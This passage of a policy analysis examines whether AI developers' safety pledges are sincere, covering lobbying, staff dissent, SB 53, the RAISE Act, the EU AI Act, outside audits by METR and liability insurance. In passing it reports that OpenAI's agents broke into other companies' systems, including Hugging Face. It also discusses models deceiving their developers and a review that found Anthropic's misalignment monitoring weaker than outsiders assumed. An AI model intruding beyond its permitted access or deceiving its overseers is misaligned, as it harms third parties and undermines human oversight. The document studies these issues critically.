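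Fear of the government is another possible explanation. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had reason to distrust federal officials, and the draft would bar every agency and official outside the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. A company that cared about catastrophic risk could sincerely fear that a hostile administration would misuse the power to block models, but it would also have a commercial interest in limiting that power.

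After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published an outline for legislation that was much stricter:

| | **Anthropic's draft bill, October** | **Amodei's essay, November** |
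|---|---|---|
| **Outside checks** | Evaluators who can certify themselves | Audits, and evaluators with employee-like access inside each company |
| **Blocking a model** | Only through a court, for an imminent risk | Government authority to block training or release |
| **Speed** | Some provisions on automated AI research | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next |
| **State laws on frontier AI** | Federal law overrides them | States can go further in most areas |

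In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued. Companies that want a law mainly for their own protection usually ask for compliance to shield them from lawsuits.

The critics may have changed Anthropic's mind, or its chief executive may find it easier to support strict rules in an essay than its lobbyists do in a bill. Amodei's outline also came out only after Anthropic had sold its shares, as did the news of the training delay. The next text that Anthropic's lobbyists give to Congress will be better evidence than either document, and if it still lets evaluators certify themselves, the essay will look like publicity.

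### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to serve its own interests. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning that evaluations and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If they cost every developer $50 million a year, a start-up with annual sales of $100 million would pay half of its sales. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would pay less than a tenth of 1 percent of its annual sales. Sacks also said that the rules would not work for the many small models that companies build for their own use.

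Anthropic's position in the market strengthens the charge of self-interest. When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to list its shares. The leading company has the most to gain from rules that keep competitors from catching up. There are precedents in the chemical industry. DuPont backed a treaty that would create a market for chemicals only a few large companies could make, and large chemical producers backed inspections that put a heavier burden on small ones.

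A developer that sincerely feared a catastrophe would also want rules that bind its rivals, as would a DNA manufacturer that screens its orders. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as saying that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Seeking such a law therefore doesn't show whether a company is worried or cynical. The law's details are better evidence of the company's motives, particularly those that would burden the proposer more than its competitors.

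By that standard, the 60-to-90-day wait counts somewhat in Amodei's favour. It would most hold back the developers with the strongest models while followers used the time to catch up, and a 90-day wait could use up a three-month lead. An exemption for small companies would be another useful sign. A federal law with a revenue threshold like California's would answer much of Sacks's complaint about start-ups, but it would not satisfy safety advocates, who warn that people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

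Sacks and Hashim attribute opposite commercial strategies to Anthropic. Sacks thinks the company wants rules heavy enough to crush small competitors, while Hashim thinks it wants rules light enough not to constrain it. They were criticising different texts, and a company could try both strategies. But a bill that lets evaluators compete on price would do little to keep start-ups out, so the October draft fits pre-emption better than an attempt to burden rivals.

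### How OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a policy that would spare AI companies from burdensome state laws and rely on a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked the same month for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. OpenAI's request is some of the clearest written evidence that a developer has offered voluntary cooperation in place of binding rules, although any company operating nationwide has an ordinary reason to avoid 50 different sets of state rules.

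OpenAI made a more specific request that August, while California was considering SB 53. It urged the governor to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. If he had agreed, OpenAI's signature on the European code would have saved it money in California. Researchers who count only the European benefits of signing would therefore underestimate *b*, the market benefit or regulatory saving. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, but like other major developers it already published the kind of safety framework the bill required.

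Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These totals cover all subjects, not only AI safety. Larger sums went to election campaigns. Leading the Future, a fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta set up its own funds to support state politicians who favour lighter rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

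Spending is harder to fake than a statement, and it shows that these companies wanted different laws, but not why they wanted them. Anthropic's donation would make sense for a company that feared catastrophe, but also for one that expected to cope with regulation better than its competitors.

By the end of 2026, the public statements of several of the companies had become much more alike. VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November, the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. That same week Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

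Brockman helped launch a campaign against strict state laws and, 15 months later, signed a call for limits on AI itself. The two positions are compatible if he wants one national or global rule. He may also have changed his mind after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026. But Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, as VandeHei and Allen note, and a company risks very little by asking for a law it does not expect to get.

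### What staff say

Employees know more than outsiders about how their companies treat risk, but have less control than their leaders over what the companies promise. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask their own employers to stop, as one would expect if they thought a pause by a single company would achieve little. The letter is good evidence that many staff are worried, but weaker evidence that their leaders are, though Amodei published an essay with almost the same title less than seven weeks later. He may have done so because he agreed with his staff or because he wanted to keep them.

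In November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei confirmed part of this account by disclosing that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule. The report gives no count of the worried employees, so "many" could mean a majority or a vocal minority. Staff who talk to journalists about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues.

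Resigning costs an employee more than signing a letter, because it means giving up a salary and perhaps valuable shares. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* mentions an Anthropic researcher who quit and warned that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the chance that AI causes human extinction at more than 10 percent. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. People who hold such views and keep working on AI usually say that they can do more good inside the company. That may be true, but their pay also gives them a motive to believe it.

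OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such disputes. The company said it had fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job.

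Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have reasonable rules about secrets and still enforce them more eagerly against people who embarrass it. To judge, outsiders would need to see the messages and know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff outside the safety teams. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, in which case outsiders will learn less from OpenAI's staff in future.

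### How staff concern becomes a commercial motive

Suppose that losing an experienced researcher costs a developer $3 million in recruitment and delayed work. If joining a framework persuades ten researchers to stay, joining saves the company $30 million. The researchers' concern about risk is then part of the company's *b*, and a chief executive who doesn't share that concern would sign to keep them. Amodei describes the same mechanism in his account of recruits who tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic, and he thinks its effects are very strong.

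Pressure from staff may improve conduct more than pressure from the public does, because a promise to test models can satisfy customers who never learn whether the tests took place, but not the staff who would run them. But Mowshowitz worries that job candidates will praise whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits value. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, advised people who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. If many did, those who remained would put less pressure on their employers.

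Staff also own shares. An employee whose savings depend on the share price has a reason to accept lower safety standards, though one who has already become rich can more easily afford to resign.

No published survey appears to have asked AI company employees why their employers sign commitments. The interviews at 16 members of Responsible Care show that such research is possible. A survey of AI staff could ask what changed after their company signed, whether anyone expected the pledge to affect legislation, and whether managers had ever delayed a release because of it. Most employees could answer the first and third questions from experience, but fewer could answer the second, because few took part in the decision to sign.

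Executives who took part in the decision to sign would be poor witnesses to their own motives. They have to consider lawyers, investors and regulators when they speak, and they may misremember. Someone who signed for several reasons will tend to recall the most admirable one, particularly if the company has since repeated it in public. Minutes and emails from the weeks before a signing would be more reliable, but outsiders usually see them only after a lawsuit.

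## Laws, audits and insurance behind AI commitments

A company will keep a promise if breaking it costs more than keeping it, whatever its executives' motives. Suppose breaking a promise saves a developer *c* and brings a penalty *F* with probability *q*. A developer that cares only about profit, and whose customers aren't watching, keeps the promise only if *q* × *F* ≥ *c*. Laws set *F*, and audits raise *q*. Insurance instead replaces a small chance of a disastrous loss with an annual premium.

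### From published frameworks to legal duties

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own published safety framework and to publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the day it releases a new model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably break the law.

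But the developer still sets the framework's danger thresholds and chooses its safeguards. The law penalizes the company for violating its current framework, but allows it to weaken those thresholds or safeguards if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties. Even a company worried about global risk might do this, since few lawyers would let a client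 turn an aspiration into a legal duty, but the public then has a legal guarantee only of the weaker promise.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion works out to about $1 million every eight minutes. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would embarrass a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but the fine alone would not make a profit-seeking developer delay a release by a day.

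SB 53's rules on incidents are also narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, if it leads to a catastrophe, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not have qualified. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

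The law protects employees responsible for safety if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator, which Tomek Korbak said his dispute with OpenAI was about.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. The legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that cut the fines and removed the ban.

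The European Union's AI Act is much stricter. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce severe risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, though models already on sale a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. The three laws compare as follows:

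| | **SB 53** | **RAISE Act** | **EU AI Act** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold for the strictest duties** | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's | 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
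| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

The maximum European fine, 3 percent of annual revenue, would be about $138 million based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. A fine in 2027 could be far larger, because 3 percent of the company's revenue from the third quarter of 2026 alone is about $500 million. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers make the code of practice less dependent on developers' goodwill than any other framework they have signed.

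The American laws are also less secure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that Congress had already failed to impose a moratorium on such laws. But a federal law could override SB 53, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft would do so. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither.

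### Suing over a broken promise

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. General consumer law is broader, and lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

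The FTC has brought many deception cases over companies' privacy promises. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order. The FTC could bring the same kind of case against an AI developer that advertised tests it never ran. A statement such as "We take safety seriously" is much harder to prove false, so deception law gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

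Fraud is harder to prove, because breaking a promise is fraud only if the company never intended to keep it. A court would have to determine the company's motive, with access to emails that the public rarely sees.

Negligence doesn't depend on a developer's motives, but it can still be hard to prove. Suppose a developer promises to test its models for hacking ability but releases one without the test, and a criminal uses that model to shut down a hospital. The hospital could cite the promise as evidence that the developer knew of the danger and considered testing a reasonable precaution. It would still have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the test would have revealed the problem, and that the criminal could not have used another company's model instead. Nobody knows yet how American courts will treat such a claim. The risk of being sued may also discourage developers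 from making promises, because a published promise gives plaintiffs more evidence to use against them.

### What auditors can see and publish

None of these penalties matters much if outsiders can't discover the breach. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out any important deception by the company. As of January 2026, existing audits had reached only the first level, and the top two were not yet feasible.

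In spring 2026, METR overcame some of these limits in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no redactions mattered to its conclusions except those marked in the text.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the company's evidence. A staff survey that Anthropic cited was small and coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Other evidence, including METR's own evaluations of the model, persuaded METR.

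The October review, on misalignment, reached a similar conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought that the risk of catastrophic harm had probably been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their finding about July offers limited reassurance, since Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

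For that review, Jurkovic and colleagues could draw only on Anthropic's internal report. It contained examples missing from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. This counts slightly in its favour, although suppressing a review by a well-known evaluator would also have been embarrassing.

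Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced better terms for METR staff, including access like that of employees. It linked this to the White House accord's promise of outside auditors. Six evaluators moved into Anthropic, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

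Anthropic soon used that right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Both a company worried about a race and a company trying to win one would want to keep such information private.

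*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so it was probably not a lie, but without METR's deeper access the public would not have known how close the figure was to 2.

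Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can instead of trying to check companies' safety claims, which she considers too imprecise for anyone to verify (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Scientists outside the companies could then draw their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work. By that standard the November assessment was a mixed success, because METR saw more than before but its readers had to take more on trust.

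METR may also not be independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Money could fix the staffing problem, and rules on conflicts of interest could deal with the social ties. The lack of secure authority is harder to fix, because a company that can dismiss its evaluator is most likely to do so when the findings would harm it most. METR could protest publicly, but it could not make Anthropic restore its access.

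A law could remove that weakness by requiring audits. An early version of SB 53 would have required them starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law requires developers only to describe their approach to using outside assessors.

### When insurers make companies safer

Even a large fine or court judgment has less effect on a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer can lose only the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion a year. A precaution that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 billion a year but the developer's expected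 loss by only $500 million, so a developer that cares only about profit won't take it.

Now suppose that the developer had to buy insurance for the full $500 billion. A fair premium would be $5 billion, and an insurer that could verify the precaution would cut it by $2.5 billion. The developer would then pay for the precaution out of self-interest. It would never buy this policy voluntarily, though, because the premium is five times its own expected loss. (These numbers are invented, and no insurer could cover such a sum today.)

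Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues more generally that insurance reduces harm only if something is already making companies too careless, such as limited assets, a race for customers, overconfident founders or the hope of a government bailout. Insurers must also do enough to outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else pays for accidents. They can charge risky customers more, inspect them, make them bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. But insurers have underpriced risks to win business, and have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information.

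Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, because customers already punish companies for ordinary faults. Frontier AI meets the first condition well, since Trout finds a race for market share, overconfidence and a shared reputation that no company has enough reason to protect. Most of what would make insurers effective is missing:

- A legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude.
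- A single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual that they own together, as nuclear operators own theirs.
- A ban on meeting the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that belongs to the company it insures, which would leave the risk where it started.
- Liability rules that make clear who pays after an accident, preferably without a long dispute about fault.

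Trout doubts that such an insurer would appear without a mandate. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks, and urge governments to settle those requests quickly. Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable accidents also supports Trout's doubt. A mandate would have to start with a coverage limit far below the worst possible loss, and a lower limit means the premium reflects less of the danger. In the example above, the fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $100 million, and halving the risk would save only $50 million.

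### Did the pledges lead to the laws?

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as a first step towards binding rules. They argue that companies learn to test for dangers nobody has measured before, evaluators gain experience, and legislators can later copy what works. Critics reply that a pledge lets politicians say the problem is being handled, and that companies use the extra time to weaken any eventual law.

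SB 53 is some good evidence for the supporters' view, because it builds on the frameworks that major developers were already publishing. A law written in July 2023 could not have required a company to follow its safety framework, because no major developer had published one. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, and New York soon used it as one.

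Other parts of the record suit the critics better. Steptoe notes that earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch". Most measures survived only if companies were already taking them:

| Measure | Earlier voluntary practice | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish a safety framework** | Common among major developers | Required |
| **Publish safety results with a new model** | Common, but sometimes late | Required on time |
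| **Report serious incidents to the state** | Rare | Required, with a narrow definition |
| **Third-party audits** | Rare | Not required |
| **Kill switch** | No common standard | Not required |

Apart from its rules on incident reporting and whistleblower protection, the law required the worst developers to do what the best already did, and it required little more of the best. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to an official California Assembly analysis. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says Anthropic had argued for a stronger version. OpenAI asked for its signature on the European code to count as compliance. That request mostly failed, though the final law lets the state accept an equally strict federal standard for incident reports.

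The claim that pledges delay laws is harder to confirm. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53, only about a year after the first White House commitments, so the commitments had not satisfied legislators. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly objecting that it targeted the largest models regardless of how people used them. The veto delayed legislation by a year, until SB 53 became law without some of the stricter rules. There is little sign that the pledges caused the veto.

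The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of these pledges existed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy suggested that codes of conduct should replace binding duties for the most general models, but the final Act kept the duties and uses a code as a way of meeting them. Congress is the critics' best case, since it had passed no comparable law more than three years after the first pledge. But it has also failed for much longer to pass a general privacy law, so the pledges may not explain its inaction on AI.

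The pledges therefore seem to have influenced the content of the laws more than their timing. If that continues, the auditors that developers are hiring under the White House accord could considerably affect future laws. Once six companies have auditors, a legislature can require audits without asking those companies to change much. But by then the companies will have largely decided what an audit involves, and a law that copies their practice could include the developer's right to redact the evidence.
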